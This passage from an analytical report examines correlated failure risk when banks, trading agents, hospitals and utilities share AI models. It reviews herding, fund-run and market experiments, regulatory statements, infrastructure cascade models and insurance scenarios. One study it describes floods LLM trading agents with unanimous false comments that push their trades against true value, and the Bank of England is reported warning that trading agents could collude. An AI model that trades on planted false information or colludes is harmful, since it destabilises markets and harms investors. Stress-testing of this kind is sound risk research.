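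That doesn't follow from the estimate. Because peers are banks of similar size, anything that raised large banks' profits in the years when they began to mention AI would also produce a positive estimate. The method removes shocks that hit all banks equally, but not those that hit mainly large ones. When Kikuchi linked banks by distance instead of size, both estimates were less than 1.5 standard errors from zero. The sample size is also puzzling. The study has profit figures for 13,777 bank-quarters, yet it reports 24,270 observations for each regression, including those limited to large banks or to small banks.

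A second part of the study tries to measure how adopting AI affects banks. It compares ten adopting banks with 36 others and finds that adoption reduced return on equity by 4.28 percentage points. Kikuchi's own check on this method requires that the two groups not differ before adoption, but the adopters were already falling behind, and their return on equity was about 3.1 points lower in the quarter before. Even if adoption did reduce profits at the ten banks, that wouldn't show whether they would fail together.

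More generally, Nagaraj and Lee explain that a shared fault, contagion, and institutions responding to each other can all leave the same pattern in aggregate data. To tell them apart, researchers need an outside event that changes conditions for some institutions but not others. An outage at a single provider would be ideal, since researchers could compare banks that used that provider with similar banks that did not. They would first have to know which banks used it, and Kikuchi names the lack of such data as a limitation.

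### A simpler model and a real map

Nagaraj and Lee's model avoids the two most doubtful steps in Leytes's. A fault in the shared foundation model harms every agent directly, without an epidemic among providers, and the harm counts even if it doesn't become a bad debt. Because of this simplicity, their model can't show which provider matters most or which institutions would suffer a second round of damage.

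They also sketch a group of AI assistants that sort patients by urgency. These assistants can do little to compromise each other, so contagion is weak, and the main danger is an update that makes them all misjudge patients at once. This is almost the opposite of Leytes's epidemic, and it seems a better starting point for hospitals that share an endpoint, though the sketch uses no patient data.

Cen and colleagues mapped the links among real companies but did not simulate failures. They grouped the companies into densely linked clusters, and about 55% of all links run between clusters. Google is linked to 574 companies outside its own cluster, OpenAI to 496 and Microsoft to 459. From this they infer that the industry is sensitive to the failure of these companies. That is plausible, but many of the links are partnerships or investments, and an outage at OpenAI would not stop the work of a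 company that had only invested in it.

A researcher could run a corrected version of Leytes's simulation on the supply links in this map, which would put real providers at the top. But the map doesn't show how much of a bank's work depends on each link or how soon the bank could replace it.

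## Do trading and advice agents built on the same model act alike under stress?

A shared model can also destabilise a market without any service failing, even if each answer is reasonable for the person who asked. Suppose thousands of investors ask the same model about a piece of bad news, and it advises most of them to sell. Their sales lower the price. The model takes the lower price into account and gives more pessimistic advice to the next investors who ask.

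This resembles the fire sales in banking models, with shared advice in place of a limit on leverage. The first wave of selling is common-mode because the investors act on the same judgement, while any further wave is contagion caused by the earlier sales.

### From advice to prices and back

How far the price falls depends on how strongly the agents react to it. Suppose bad news lowers a share price by 2%, and every fall of 1% makes agents sell enough to lower the price by another 0.5%. The first fall leads to a second of 1%, then a third of 0.5%, and the total approaches 4%. The general formula, from Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, is

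total fall = first fall ÷ (1 − κ)

The loop gain, κ, is the further fall, in percent, that each 1% fall causes. If κ were 0.8, the total fall would be 10%. If κ were 1 or more, the fall would not stop by itself.

The formula assumes that twice as much selling moves the price twice as far. In Kohli's main model, four times as much selling moves it only twice as far, so the loop weakens as selling grows.

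The loop can also make a fall in price smaller. If every fall of 1% leads agents to buy enough to raise the price by 0.5%, κ is −0.5 and the 2% fall shrinks to 1.3%. So the size of the fall depends on whether agents on a shared model buy or sell in response, as well as on how alike they are.

### Copies of one model do not always choose alike

The most reassuring evidence comes from two Federal Reserve economists, Hansen and Lee (2025). *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* repeats an experiment on herding, in which traders ignore their own information to follow others. Earlier researchers had run the experiment with 32 finance professionals in London.

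In an experiment designed for professional traders, eight participants take turns trading an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each sees the price, the earlier trades and a private hint that is right 70% of the time. Hansen and Lee replaced the professionals with copies of a language model. They did this for four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Nova Pro) and averaged the results.

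In one version of the game, following your own hint is always best. The AI agents did so in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. In another version, herding (following the crowd) is sometimes best. The AI agents followed their hints in 97% of decisions in that version, compared with 51% for the professionals. The AI agents never herded, although herding would have been the best choice more than a third of the time.

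The agents avoided herding partly because they often made the mistake of ignoring what other people's trades revealed. In nearly two-thirds of their explanations, they valued the asset from their own hint alone, at 70 after a good hint and 30 after a bad one. One agent with a bad hint bought at 15.52 because that was less than 30, even though earlier traders had mostly sold. In a real market this habit would slow justified price falls as well as panics.

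The agents' failure to herd when herding is profitable may not persist at trading firms, either, because a firm that tuned its agents for profit would have a reason to correct it. When Hansen and Lee told the agents when herding would be profitable, the agents herded in 47% of decisions in the second version, and their average earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency.

The experiment also leaves out the main danger of a shared model, because each agent gets its own hint. Eight independent hints would all be wrong about once in 15,000 rounds, while one shared hint would mislead all eight agents 30% of the time. Hansen and Lee say explicitly that they do not study the effect of many firms using one model.

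In one variation, Hansen and Lee changed the hints from white for good and blue for bad to red for good and green for bad, against the usual convention. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then traded in the wrong direction in every decision, despite clear instructions, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost unaffected. In a market full of agents built on the older model, they would all have traded in the wrong direction at the same time, and tests with ordinary colours would not have revealed the problem beforehand.

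### Running for the exit

A European Central Bank working paper tests a different kind of stress, in which investors have to guess what others will do. In its game, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, give 50 investors equal shares in a fund, and 30 of them can redeem (take their money out) early. A redeemer gets 1. To pay this, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, so redemptions hurt those who stay. If W investors redeem, each one who stays gets

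2θ × (50 − 1.25W) ÷ (50 − W)

where θ is the strength of the economy, from 0 to 1. If θ is 0.6 and nobody redeems, staying pays 1.2. If 20 redeem, it pays exactly 1, and if more do, it pays less than redeeming. Below a θ of 0.5, redeeming is best whatever the others do, and above 0.77 staying is. In between, the best choice depends on the others.

Anand and colleagues filled the 30 places first with Q-learning agents, simple programs that learn by trial and error, and then with 30 separate calls to the language model DeepSeek R1. Within each group, all the agents made the same choice when the right choice was clear. In the middle range, the Q-learners all redeemed below about 0.56 and all stayed invested above it, while some of the language-model investors redeemed and others stayed.

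This is surprising because the 30 copies had identical instructions and a setting that suppresses randomness. Anand and colleagues examined the copies' written reasoning and found that tiny numerical differences between calls had led them to different assumptions about the other investors. Some copies expected everyone to stay, some expected the worst, and others treated both choices as equally likely. Sharing a model therefore doesn't guarantee the same action when a decision is finely balanced.

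In a second version, θ is the probability that the fund earns its full return, and otherwise those who stay get nothing. The average payoff is unchanged, but the added risk made the Q-learners redeem far too often, even where staying was clearly better. The language-model investors behaved almost exactly as before.

The Q-learners run because a few defaults in a row can make them undervalue staying. After each round, a Q-learner moves its estimate of a choice's value one-tenth of the way towards the latest payoff. Suppose θ is 0.8 and the learner correctly values staying at 1.6. One default lowers the estimate to 1.44, and five in a row lower it to 0.94. Redeeming for a certain 1 now looks better, so the learner redeems and rarely stays again to find out that its estimate is too low. Each Q-learner learned separately, so a shared learning method was enough to make them all run.

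In a third version, each language-model investor received a slightly different estimate of θ instead of θ itself. All 30 now reasoned that they should redeem if their estimate was below some threshold. With θ at 0.55, 16 redeemed and 14 stayed, because their estimates fell on different sides of the threshold. Different information can evidently lead agents that reason alike to act differently.

But the language-model investors chose only once and never saw anyone else redeem. The game tests how a run might start, without the falling prices and news reports that would feed it. The investors also redeemed less when the prompt used a neutral description instead of one about a fund. If many advice companies used similar prompts, that could also make their agents act alike.

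### When every agent reads the same false news

Ross and colleagues let the agents' trades move the price. Their simulated market has one asset, whose true value starts at 100, jumps to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds and drops to 90 after two-thirds. Each market contains copies of a single Claude or Gemini model, along with traders who buy and sell at random. The agents see the price, their own holdings and a noisy estimate of the true value.

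With honest information, the agents kept the price closer to the true value as they replaced more of the random traders. When agents made up the whole market, the average gap between price and true value was 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet is the most capable of the three on general benchmarks, but it placed the smallest orders for a given gap, so it corrected prices most slowly.

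Ross and colleagues then gave every agent eight comments in every round, all claiming that the estimate of the true value was 25–30% too high. If the estimate is 120, an agent that believes the comments will value the asset at only 92 to 96 and sell at 100 when it should buy. In markets made up entirely of agents, the average gap between price and value grew to between five and seven times the gap in a market of random traders.

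Every order moved the price in the right direction when the comments were harmless, but with false comments the share that did so fell to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet.

This is good evidence that a shared source of false information can turn agents from stabilizing the market to endangering it. But the test was about as severe as one could design. The agents received a constant stream of unanimous comments with instructions to trade on the lower value, and no one in the market traded on the true value.

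The experiment is weaker evidence about sharing a model, because each market contained only one family of models and so it can't show whether a mixture would have done better. Ross and colleagues' theory implies that mixing would help little, because the false comments reach every family. The claim that better models create riskier markets rests mostly on their earlier finding that more capable models trade more alike. Three models are too few to show that capability itself made the simulated markets worse.

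### Shared opinions or shared selling rules?

Kohli's model of wealth management is closer to a real market in some ways, but its agents follow fixed rules and are not language models. They trade shares in 20 large American companies, with underlying price movements taken from real data for 1990–2022. Kohli based the similarity of the agents' opinions on measurements of real models, including measurements by Ross and colleagues.

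Each client's agent assesses the shares, adjusts the portfolio and checks its risk every day. Half of the agents have a volatility target and cut the client's shareholdings when prices swing more. If the target is 15% a year and volatility rises to 30%, the agent halves the shareholdings. Three in ten agents follow a drawdown rule and halve the client's exposure after a 15% loss.

Kohli measures how far the agents' own trading pushes the market down over five days. In the worst 1% of periods, this fall exceeds 0.62% if agents manage 1% of the market, 1.41% if they manage 5%, and 2.16% if they manage 15%. Agents that check risk daily and trade at once cause falls about 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those caused by an older kind of automated adviser that works from the same opinions but reviews each client monthly.

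Sharing a model had almost no effect on these falls. One provider has 80.5% of consumer chatbot use, and at that concentration the agents' opinions are only as varied as those of about two independent investors, but splitting the clients equally among ten providers did not reduce the falls. An agent that prefers one share to another buys the first and sells the second, so the market as a whole barely moves. The risk rules cause the falls by making many agents cut their total shareholdings at the same time.

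Sharing mattered much more when Kohli tampered with one provider. A false, pessimistic signal caused a fall of 1.05% when it reached a provider with 80% of the agents, but only 0.19% when it reached one of ten equal providers. When the signal reached every provider, the fall was a little over 1.2% in both cases. Having several providers therefore protects a market against a fault in one of them, but not against false news that reaches all of them.

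However, the result about market-wide selling depends on the strong assumption in Kohli's model that agents on every provider use the same risk rules. Changing providers therefore cannot change when they sell. If the language model determined when to cut a client's risk, clients on the same language model would share a selling rule, and spreading them over several language models might reduce market-wide selling.

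### Which remedies worked in the simulation?

Kohli tested six measures and two combinations, each against an identical market without it. The table gives the change in the rare five-day fall, with agents managing 5% of the market:

| Measure | Change in the fall |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | 0% (± 5) |
| Much more personalised opinions | +6% (± 3) |
| Large random changes to each agent's opinions | +12% (± 4) |
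| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% (± 6) |
| A cap on agents' trading once it passes 20% of daily volume | −35% (± 4) |
| Varying the settings of the risk rules between clients | −52% (± 6) |
| The last three measures together | −63% (± 4) |

The three measures that worked all change how and when agents sell. Together they had no measurable cost to clients, and they reduced the fall by 59–70% under 14 other sets of assumptions. Adding more providers and more personal advice did not reduce the fall further.

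The best countermeasure depends on the trading rule. Varying the settings works well for volatility targets, which otherwise all respond to the same market swings. It does little for drawdown rules, which cause large, sudden sales. Slower trading helps more with those rules.

Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market, and fast crashes seem to be the main danger. In the 2020 crash, the agents added 8.6 percentage points to a fall of 39.7%. With the three measures, the extra fall was 2.5 points, though the uncertainty was about as large as that figure. In 2008 the agents made the low slightly shallower, because they sold early and had begun to buy again before prices reached the bottom.

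### A warning index for regulators

A regulator could not see each agent's rules, so Kohli built a fragility index from totals:

index = price impact × market volatility × √(variability of agents' trading) ÷ (1 − κ)

Price impact is how far a given amount of trading moves the price. Variability refers to the agents' combined daily buying or selling as a share of normal volume. If this variability quadruples, the index doubles.

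Kohli created 240 artificial markets with different settings, calculated the index from the first half of each, and used it to predict the rare falls in the second half. In markets held back for testing, the index explained 56% of the variation, the agents' share of the market explained 23%, and provider concentration explained none.

These results may not carry over to real markets. The index and the artificial markets use the same square-root rule for price impact, so the test partly measures how well the index recovers Kohli's assumptions. The index also did equally well without its feedback term, so in practice it measured how much the agents traded together and how easily prices moved. That is useful, but it is not evidence that the index could detect a feedback loop about to run out of control.

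### Why the findings differ

The four studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they put different agents in different situations:

| Study | Who decides | What the agents know | Do they see the effects of others' trades? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen and Lee | Copies of one language model | Independent private hints | Yes, after each trade |
| Anand and colleagues | Copies of one language model, or Q-learners | The same figure, or private estimates | Language models do not; Q-learners do, through their payoffs |
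| Ross and colleagues | Copies of one language model, with random traders | Similar estimates and the same comments | Yes |
| Kohli | Fixed rules | The same prices and risk calculations, and partly shared opinions | Yes |

The results differ mostly because of the information the agents received. Agents given separate hints or estimates made different choices, while agents that read the same false comments made the same mistake. Hansen and Lee's result may be least reliable in a real crisis, when it matters most, because most agents would probably see the same headlines and falling prices.

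The studies also measure different things. Hansen and Lee count selling as herding only when agents ignore their own information, so they would not count a case where every agent sold because it had read the same news, even though the price would fall just as far as it would from herding.

Behaviour also depends on the type of agent. Anand and colleagues' Q-learners reacted strongly to a risk that hardly affected the language model, and the two Claude models in the colour experiment behaved in opposite ways. General findings about "AI traders" are therefore unlikely to hold.

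Ross and colleagues see similar models as a central source of risk, whereas Kohli attributes market-wide selling mostly to similar risk rules. Running Kohli's market with language models that choose when to cut risk would directly test this remaining disagreement.

None of the studies covers AI agents in a live market, so we can't tell from them how many firms let an agent trade without approval, or how much those firms' instructions and data differ. Human investors might buy when agents push prices too low, or might see the selling coming and sell first. Kohli notes that data on agents' trading do not yet exist at scale, and surveys are a poor substitute. In one that Kohli cites, 62% of 938 American investors said they used AI tools for investment decisions, but that could mean asking a chatbot about a share rather than letting it trade.

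### The Bank of England's own simulations

The Bank of England has begun to study the problem. In a letter dated 1 April 2026, Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. She wrote that the Bank's tests would focus on herding that could amplify sell-offs during stress, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026).

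Breeden (2026) said in *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June, that the Bank was working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulated markets of language-model agents, to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. The work could also explore remedies, such as a switch that stops trading across a market when faulty models cause a collapse. Breeden gave no results. Breeden also said that trading firms seemed to use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, though this could change quickly.

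The warnings grew more frequent in the autumn. In October, the Bank of England was considering a stress test of AI's effect on finance (Claims Journal, *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector*, 2026). In November, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned that trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and make it harder to buy and sell (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026).

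In its November assessment, the committee also considered what might happen when many agents respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The summary of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) mentions recent incidents that showed how hard it is to control groups of interacting agents, but it focuses more on cyberattacks and operational failures.

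The same summary describes a current case of investors using similar strategies, which it does not attribute to AI. Many hedge funds use borrowed money to make similar trades in government bonds, and the Bank's market contacts suggest that funds cutting back these positions helped push up French borrowing costs. Anyone looking for the effect of shared models in live trading data will have to separate it from this older kind of crowding.

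## Can the methods be extended to hospitals, power and other infrastructure?

Hospitals, power companies and payment systems mostly harm each other by failing to deliver a service, whereas banks pass losses to each other through debts and asset prices. Hospitals and payment systems need electricity, and power companies need payment systems to pay their suppliers. Engineers have built models of such failures, and an analyst could add a shared AI model to them fairly easily. It is much harder to find out how much hospitals and utilities depend on AI.

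### Losses that pass between sectors

Haimes and Jiang introduced the inoperability input-output model in *Leontief-Based Model of Risk in Complex Interconnected Infrastructures* (2001). They adapted the work of the economist Wassily Leontief, who described how much each industry buys from every other. A sector's inoperability, q, is the share of its planned output that it fails to produce. The basic equation is

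q = A*q + c*

Here c* is the loss the original event directly causes in each sector, and A* is a table of how strongly each sector relies on the others. If the table's entry for hospitals' reliance on electricity is 0.4, a 10% loss of electricity reduces hospital output by 4%.

Suppose an AI model that all three sectors use fails. All the numbers here are invented:

| | Electricity | Payments | Hospitals |
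|---|---|---|---|
| Direct loss from the AI failure | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Reliance on electricity | – | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Reliance on payments | 0.1 | – | 0.2 |
| Loss after one round of knock-on effects | 11% | 15% | 26% |
| Loss after two rounds | 11.5% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| Final loss | 11.6% | 15.8% | 27.8% |

In the first round, hospitals lose another 4% because of electricity and 2% because of payments. Later rounds add less and less.

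In this example, hospitals that used no AI would still lose 7.8% of their output. A backup that prevented the direct loss in electricity would reduce the hospitals' total loss from 27.8% to 22.5%, and one in payments would reduce it to 25.3%, but hospitals could not install either backup themselves.

As long as no sector stops completely, the calculation is the same as in the repaired version of DebtRank, with inoperability in place of distress, so an analyst who can run one model can run the other. Both models also use the same test for whether losses grow or die out. Losses die out if the largest eigenvalue of the table is below 1, and here it is 0.22.

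Researchers in the two fields have long been in contact. Haimes (2006) presented the model in *Risk Assessment and Management for National Interdependent Infrastructure and Economic Systems*, at a conference on systemic risk that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York co-sponsored. In the conference's background paper, Hendricks, Kambhu and Mosser had called for models of how financial flows interact with the infrastructure that supports them.

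The basic equation leaves out time, but a later version includes recovery. Each day, a sector closes part of the gap between its current loss and the loss that the equation gives. If engineers repaired the AI model and each sector closed half of its gap per day, hospitals would still have a loss of 17.8% one day later, partly because electricity and payments would not have fully recovered either.

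### Where would the coefficients come from?

Haimes's team used data from the US national accounts, which cover nearly 500 sectors. This is a big advantage over models with invented numbers, but the accounts record sales, which are a poor measure of need. The usual version of the model measures a sector's reliance on electricity by the share of its output that power companies buy, so it mainly traces the loss of customers. In Haimes's study of a power outage, coal mining and rail transport had some of the largest percentage losses, as one would expect if power stations had stopped buying coal.

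By that measure, hospitals would hardly rely on electricity, because power companies buy very little medical treatment. Hospitals' own spending is not a much better measure, because a hospital may spend less on an AI model than on laundry and still struggle to work without the model. So coefficients like the 0.4 in the example have to come from people who know what stops when the power or the AI model fails.

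People in different roles may identify very different risks. At a workshop in 2005, about 60 experts listed the risks to the computer systems that control industrial equipment. They worked in four teams, representing attackers, operators, suppliers and policymakers. Less than 10% of the detailed items on their lists overlapped. An analyst who asked only hospital managers, or only AI providers, would probably miss many risks.

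Haimes also acknowledges that the model is linear and ignores substitution, and recommends avoiding it where substitutes matter. In a linear model, the damage from two failures together is always the sum of the damage each does alone. Fialkowski and colleagues found an exception among Ecuador's seafood exporters and their suppliers. The failure of one cargo-handling firm cut the network's output by 6.5% and that of a smaller one cut it by 0.2%, but together they cut it by 35%, because the exporters could no longer replace either. But across randomly chosen pairs of firms in the whole country, the interaction raised average damage by only 0.71%. A linear model may therefore be adequate for an average pair of failures but badly underestimate the damage from the few pairs that matter most.

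For hospitals, a more basic problem is choosing what to measure. Haimes says that all three case studies in the presentation concern large financial effects, "as opposed to life or death". One estimates that health workers would lose $94 million in earnings if power took 60 days to return after an electromagnetic attack on the north-eastern United States, but lost earnings don't show how many patients would die.

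### Two networks that need each other

The inoperability model works with whole sectors, so it can't show a network breaking into pieces. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, modeled this for two networks, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each station needs one computer, and each computer needs one station. A failure then spreads as follows:

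1. Some power stations fail, and the computers that depend on them fail too.
2. The power network breaks into pieces. Only the largest piece keeps working, so the stations outside it stop, along with their computers.
3. The loss of these computers breaks up the communication network. Computers outside its largest piece stop, and so do their stations.
4. The process repeats until nothing more fails.

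The equations in the paper give the share of each network that still works at the end. For very large random networks in which each node has four links on average, the results are:

| Stations that fail at first | Stations working at the end, if they need no computers | Stations working at the end, if each needs a computer |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |

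A power network that didn't depend on computers would keep a large working piece until 75% of its stations had failed. When the power and computer networks depend on each other, raising the share of failed stations from 38% to 39% is enough to destroy both. The review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) describes the same contrast between gradual breakdown in isolated networks and abrupt collapse in interdependent ones.

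The collapse is abrupt in that a slightly larger first failure has a very different result, but it need not be fast. Buldyrev and colleagues show that close to the threshold the cascade goes through many stages, so operators might have time to interrupt it. The threshold is also less sharp in small networks, such as one formed by a city's hospitals and power stations.

A single network with a few highly connected nodes usually survives random failures well, but the same structure makes two networks more fragile when they depend on each other, because a highly connected power station may rely on a computer with only one or two links. Findings about how well banking networks with a few large hubs withstand failures may therefore not hold when the banks also depend on power and communications.

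This model probably does not describe AI and the power grid today, because it requires each network to depend on the other. Data centres need electricity, but if a power company can run the grid without an AI model, the AI model's failure will not cause a blackout that then affects the data centres. A follow-up paper, *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), covers the intermediate case of partial dependence. Parshani and Buldyrev also found that the collapse becomes gradual if the dependence is weakened enough. Dependence on AI is weaker when more power stations and hospitals can still be run by hand.

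Sharing could make the first failure much larger, though. In the model, each station has its own computer, so 39% of them are extremely unlikely to break down independently on the same day. If 40% of the stations could not run without the same endpoint, a single fault there would stop them all.

### What do hospitals use AI for?

The best figures come from surveys of American hospitals. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 81% of 2,203 hospitals were using AI in 2025. Predictive AI estimates the chance of an event, such as a patient getting worse, and much of it consists of small statistical models that don't use a foundation model.

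Many hospitals get their predictive AI from the company that makes their patient-record software. The US health department's technology office, ASTP (2025), found that 71% of hospitals had predictive AI built into their record software in 2024. The share was 90% among hospitals that used the leading maker's system and 50% among the rest. More than half of the surveyed hospitals used that maker's system. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?*, 80% of hospitals used models from their record-system maker, though this must mean 80% of the hospitals that used predictive AI.

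So the record-system maker may be a more important shared dependency for hospitals than any AI developer. If it sent out a faulty update, hundreds of hospitals could lose both their records and their predictions, even if no foundation model failed.

The surveys are less helpful about foundation models. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reports an earlier survey in which 31.5% of hospitals had generative AI built into their record systems and another 24.7% planned to within a year. Those figures come from *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, which used a single survey question about large language models, with GPT-4, Google Gemini and Nuance DAX (a note-taking tool) as examples. A hospital that answered yes could have been using any of them, so the answers don't show how many hospitals share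 a foundation model.

The surveys also count uses but don't measure how critical each use is. Among hospitals with predictive AI, 92% used it to forecast how inpatients would fare, according to Healthcare Brew's *Use of predictive AI in hospitals is growing* (2025). A nurse who checks every patient anyway may lose little when the forecast disappears, even though forecasting sounds critical. The fastest-growing uses were billing and scheduling, which sound less important. The share of hospitals using predictive AI for billing rose by 25 percentage points in a year.

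### When hospitals could not send their bills

A ransomware attack in 2024 showed how much harm a billing failure can do. Change Healthcare, owned by the insurer UnitedHealth, passes claims and payments between American hospitals, pharmacies and insurers, and was handling about 15 billion transactions a year. On 21 February, criminals locked its systems. UnitedHealth disconnected the systems to contain the attack, and hospitals across the country lost their usual way of getting paid.

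This attack is probably the best-measured failure of a supplier shared by many hospitals. The American Hospital Association surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals that March, and 94% reported financial harm. A third said it had disrupted more than half of their revenue. Almost three-quarters reported direct effects on patient care, such as delays in getting insurers to authorise treatment. These figures may be somewhat high, because the hospitals were reporting their own losses while their association was asking the government for help.

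The first stage was a common-mode failure, since the hospitals all lost the same service. Any further harm from their lack of cash, such as late payments to their own suppliers, would be contagion of the kind banking researchers study. Lending, a remedy from banking, was useful here because it can keep a hospital running while the payments it is owed are late. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, advanced more than $3 billion to hospitals and other providers and had recovered over 96% of it by June.

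The attack also shows why a single coefficient is too simple. A hospital with two months of cash barely relies on the payment system on the first day of an outage but relies on it heavily by the tenth week. The inoperability model would need a coefficient for this reliance that starts near zero and rises as the cash runs out.

Change Healthcare was not an AI provider, and its failure lasted weeks, while most AI outages last hours. The closest AI equivalent would be a billing model that many hospitals had to stop using for a month because it produced incorrect claims.

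### Power, water and telecoms

No survey of utilities seems to be as thorough as the hospital surveys, and most of the evidence comes from company announcements. The best-known American examples involve paperwork. In late 2024, Pacific Gas and Electric began introducing a generative AI tool at its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant to search technical documents. In 2025, PJM, which runs the largest power grid in the United States, announced a project with Google to speed up its reviews of requests to connect new power plants. Losing either tool would slow engineers down but would not cut off anyone's electricity.

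Utilities also use older kinds of machine learning to forecast demand or spot failing equipment. These systems usually learn from the company's own data and would keep working if a foundation model went down. Telephone companies use language models in customer service, where a failure would make customers wait longer for help but wouldn't interrupt phone service. Water companies have published even less about their use of AI.

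It is harder to tell whether foundation models control any equipment. In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries published advice on using AI in systems that run physical equipment. They told operators to keep humans involved in decisions and to plan for AI failures. The agencies presumably expected some operators to use AI this way, but they didn't report how many have.

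On this evidence, the worked example's 10% direct loss in electricity is far too high for now. If we set it to zero and keep the other numbers the same, electricity loses 1.1%, payments 10.5% and hospitals 22.5%. Knock-on effects then account for only 2.5 percentage points of the hospitals' loss, and the rest comes from their own use of AI.

Wrong answers could still reach the equipment through people. If several utilities used the same AI tool to search maintenance manuals and it gave them all the same wrong setting for a common valve, their engineers might enter it by hand. A list of the AI systems that control equipment would not include that tool.

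### How insurers add up shared losses

Insurers have a financial reason to look across sectors, because one failure could bring claims from hospitals, factories and banks at the same time. They call this accumulation. To estimate it, an insurer chooses an event, works out which clients it would affect, and applies the terms of each policy.

Suppose 400 clients depend on one AI model. Each has a policy that pays $100,000 for every hour of an outage after the first eight, up to $2 million. The total claims depend on how long the outage lasts:

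| Length of outage | Claim per client | Total claims |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | $0 | $0 |
| 15 hours | $700,000 | $280 million |
| 48 hours | $2 million | $800 million |

The method is simple and transparent, and it handles time better than most of the banking models. But it measures only what the insurer owes, so a six-hour outage could harm patients at every hospital on the list and still count as zero loss if it cost the insurer nothing.

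Lloyd's, the London insurance market, has published several scenarios of this kind. In a 2015 scenario written with the University of Cambridge, malicious software damages 50 generators and leaves 93 million people in the north-eastern United States without power. This would cost the economy an estimated $243 billion to more than $1 trillion, of which insurers would pay roughly $21 billion to $71 billion. In a 2018 scenario written with the modeling firm AIR, a leading cloud provider goes offline in the United States for three to six days. The central estimates of the losses are about $7 billion to $15 billion, of which insurers would pay no more than $3 billion. Both scenarios estimate the losses from an assumed event, and neither includes a shared AI model that gives wrong answers.

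In November 2026 the insurer Zurich and researchers at the University of St. Gallen released *The AI Resilience Challenge*, a report specifically on AI. According to Cueto (2026), in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*, the report distinguishes concentration, where organisations rely on a common provider, from correlation, where separate systems fail in similar ways because they share data, design or decision logic. Correlated failures might first appear as a pattern of complaints or lawsuits across companies with no common supplier.

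The report sorts risks into four zones according to how well people understand them and how widely losses could spread. The first contains limited losses with clear causes, which ordinary insurance policies can in principle cover. The second contains risks with identifiable causes that could affect many companies at once, such as a provider's outage. The third contains errors that are hard to understand and for which liability is unclear. In the fourth, nobody can determine the causes or the scale of the loss in advance. The largest of these losses may need schemes that governments share in, as some countries have for terrorism and natural disasters.

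The zones are a reasonable way to organise the problem, but the research behind them consists of 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) points out that the study does not estimate how often systemic AI failures happen or what they cost.

Other insurance specialists doubt that their usual methods can fill the gap. In a report quoted by Asia Insurance Review, the reinsurance broker Lockton Re and Armilla, which sells AI insurance, argue that loss histories and other standard tools become unreliable when applied to systemic AI risk. Armilla gains if companies think AI needs special cover, but the argument about loss histories is sound, because a record of separate small claims contains little information about a fault that would hit every client at once.

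Insurers' behaviour might eventually provide further evidence of whether the risk is manageable. Zurich's report lists rising premiums, lower limits and new exclusions as early signs that a risk is becoming unmanageable. In August 2026, according to Cueto, QBE, MSIG and Beazley were mostly clarifying how their existing cyber policies applied to AI and were not adding exclusions. They may consider the risk manageable, or they may not have looked at it closely because they have not yet faced a large claim.

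### Which failures would stay local?

No study in this literature has measured an AI failure that spread from one sector to another. The infrastructure models are well developed but leave out AI. The hospital surveys count AI tools but don't record what happens when those tools stop working, and the insurers' scenarios start from hypothetical events. Cueto mentions research by Swiss Re and the London School of Economics in which the 100 largest American companies reported 24% more causal links between their risks than in 2019. The increase may reflect tighter dependence or just more thorough reporting.

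Even so, we can roughly judge which failures would spread, because a failure stays local if staff can do the work themselves for as long as the AI is down. Suppose a doctor sees 20 patients in an eight-hour day with the help of a note-taking tool, and typing the notes adds six minutes per patient. If the tool fails for a day, the doctor can work two extra hours and still see everyone, so other hospitals are hardly affected. Most doctors could not keep that up for a month. If they saw only 16 patients a day, the hospital would lose 20% of its appointments, and other hospitals would start to receive those patients.

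The same reasoning suggests that if a power plant lost its document search, or a telephone company lost its chatbot, the effects would stay local for weeks. The effects of a billing failure would stay local until the company ran out of cash. Manual work offers less protection where an institution has cut the staff who used to do the job. When the AI is wrong, manual work offers no protection until someone notices and staff take over.

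Hospitals can test how well their staff would cope. Zurich recommends that organisations check whether they can keep critical activities going, override AI decisions or switch to alternatives during a disruption. A hospital could estimate its own entry in c* directly by turning off its note-taking tool for a planned day and counting the patients it saw. Repeating the test for a week would show how quickly the loss grows.

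## What data would a usable model need, and who holds it?

By turning off its note-taking tool for a day, a hospital would learn one of the numbers that a model of shared failure needs. Even a simple model needs seven kinds of information about each use of AI, and different organisations hold them:

| Information | Why the model needs it | Who is likely to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint and version behind each tool | To find institutions that would fail together | The application maker and the model provider |
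| Task | To know what would stop | The user institution |
| Criticality | To weigh the damage | The user institution, if it has tried working without the tool |
| Time and loss of quality in switching | To know how long the damage would last | The user institution, and the backup's provider for spare capacity |
| Cloud hosts and other suppliers behind the provider | To find hidden shared dependencies | The provider and its host |
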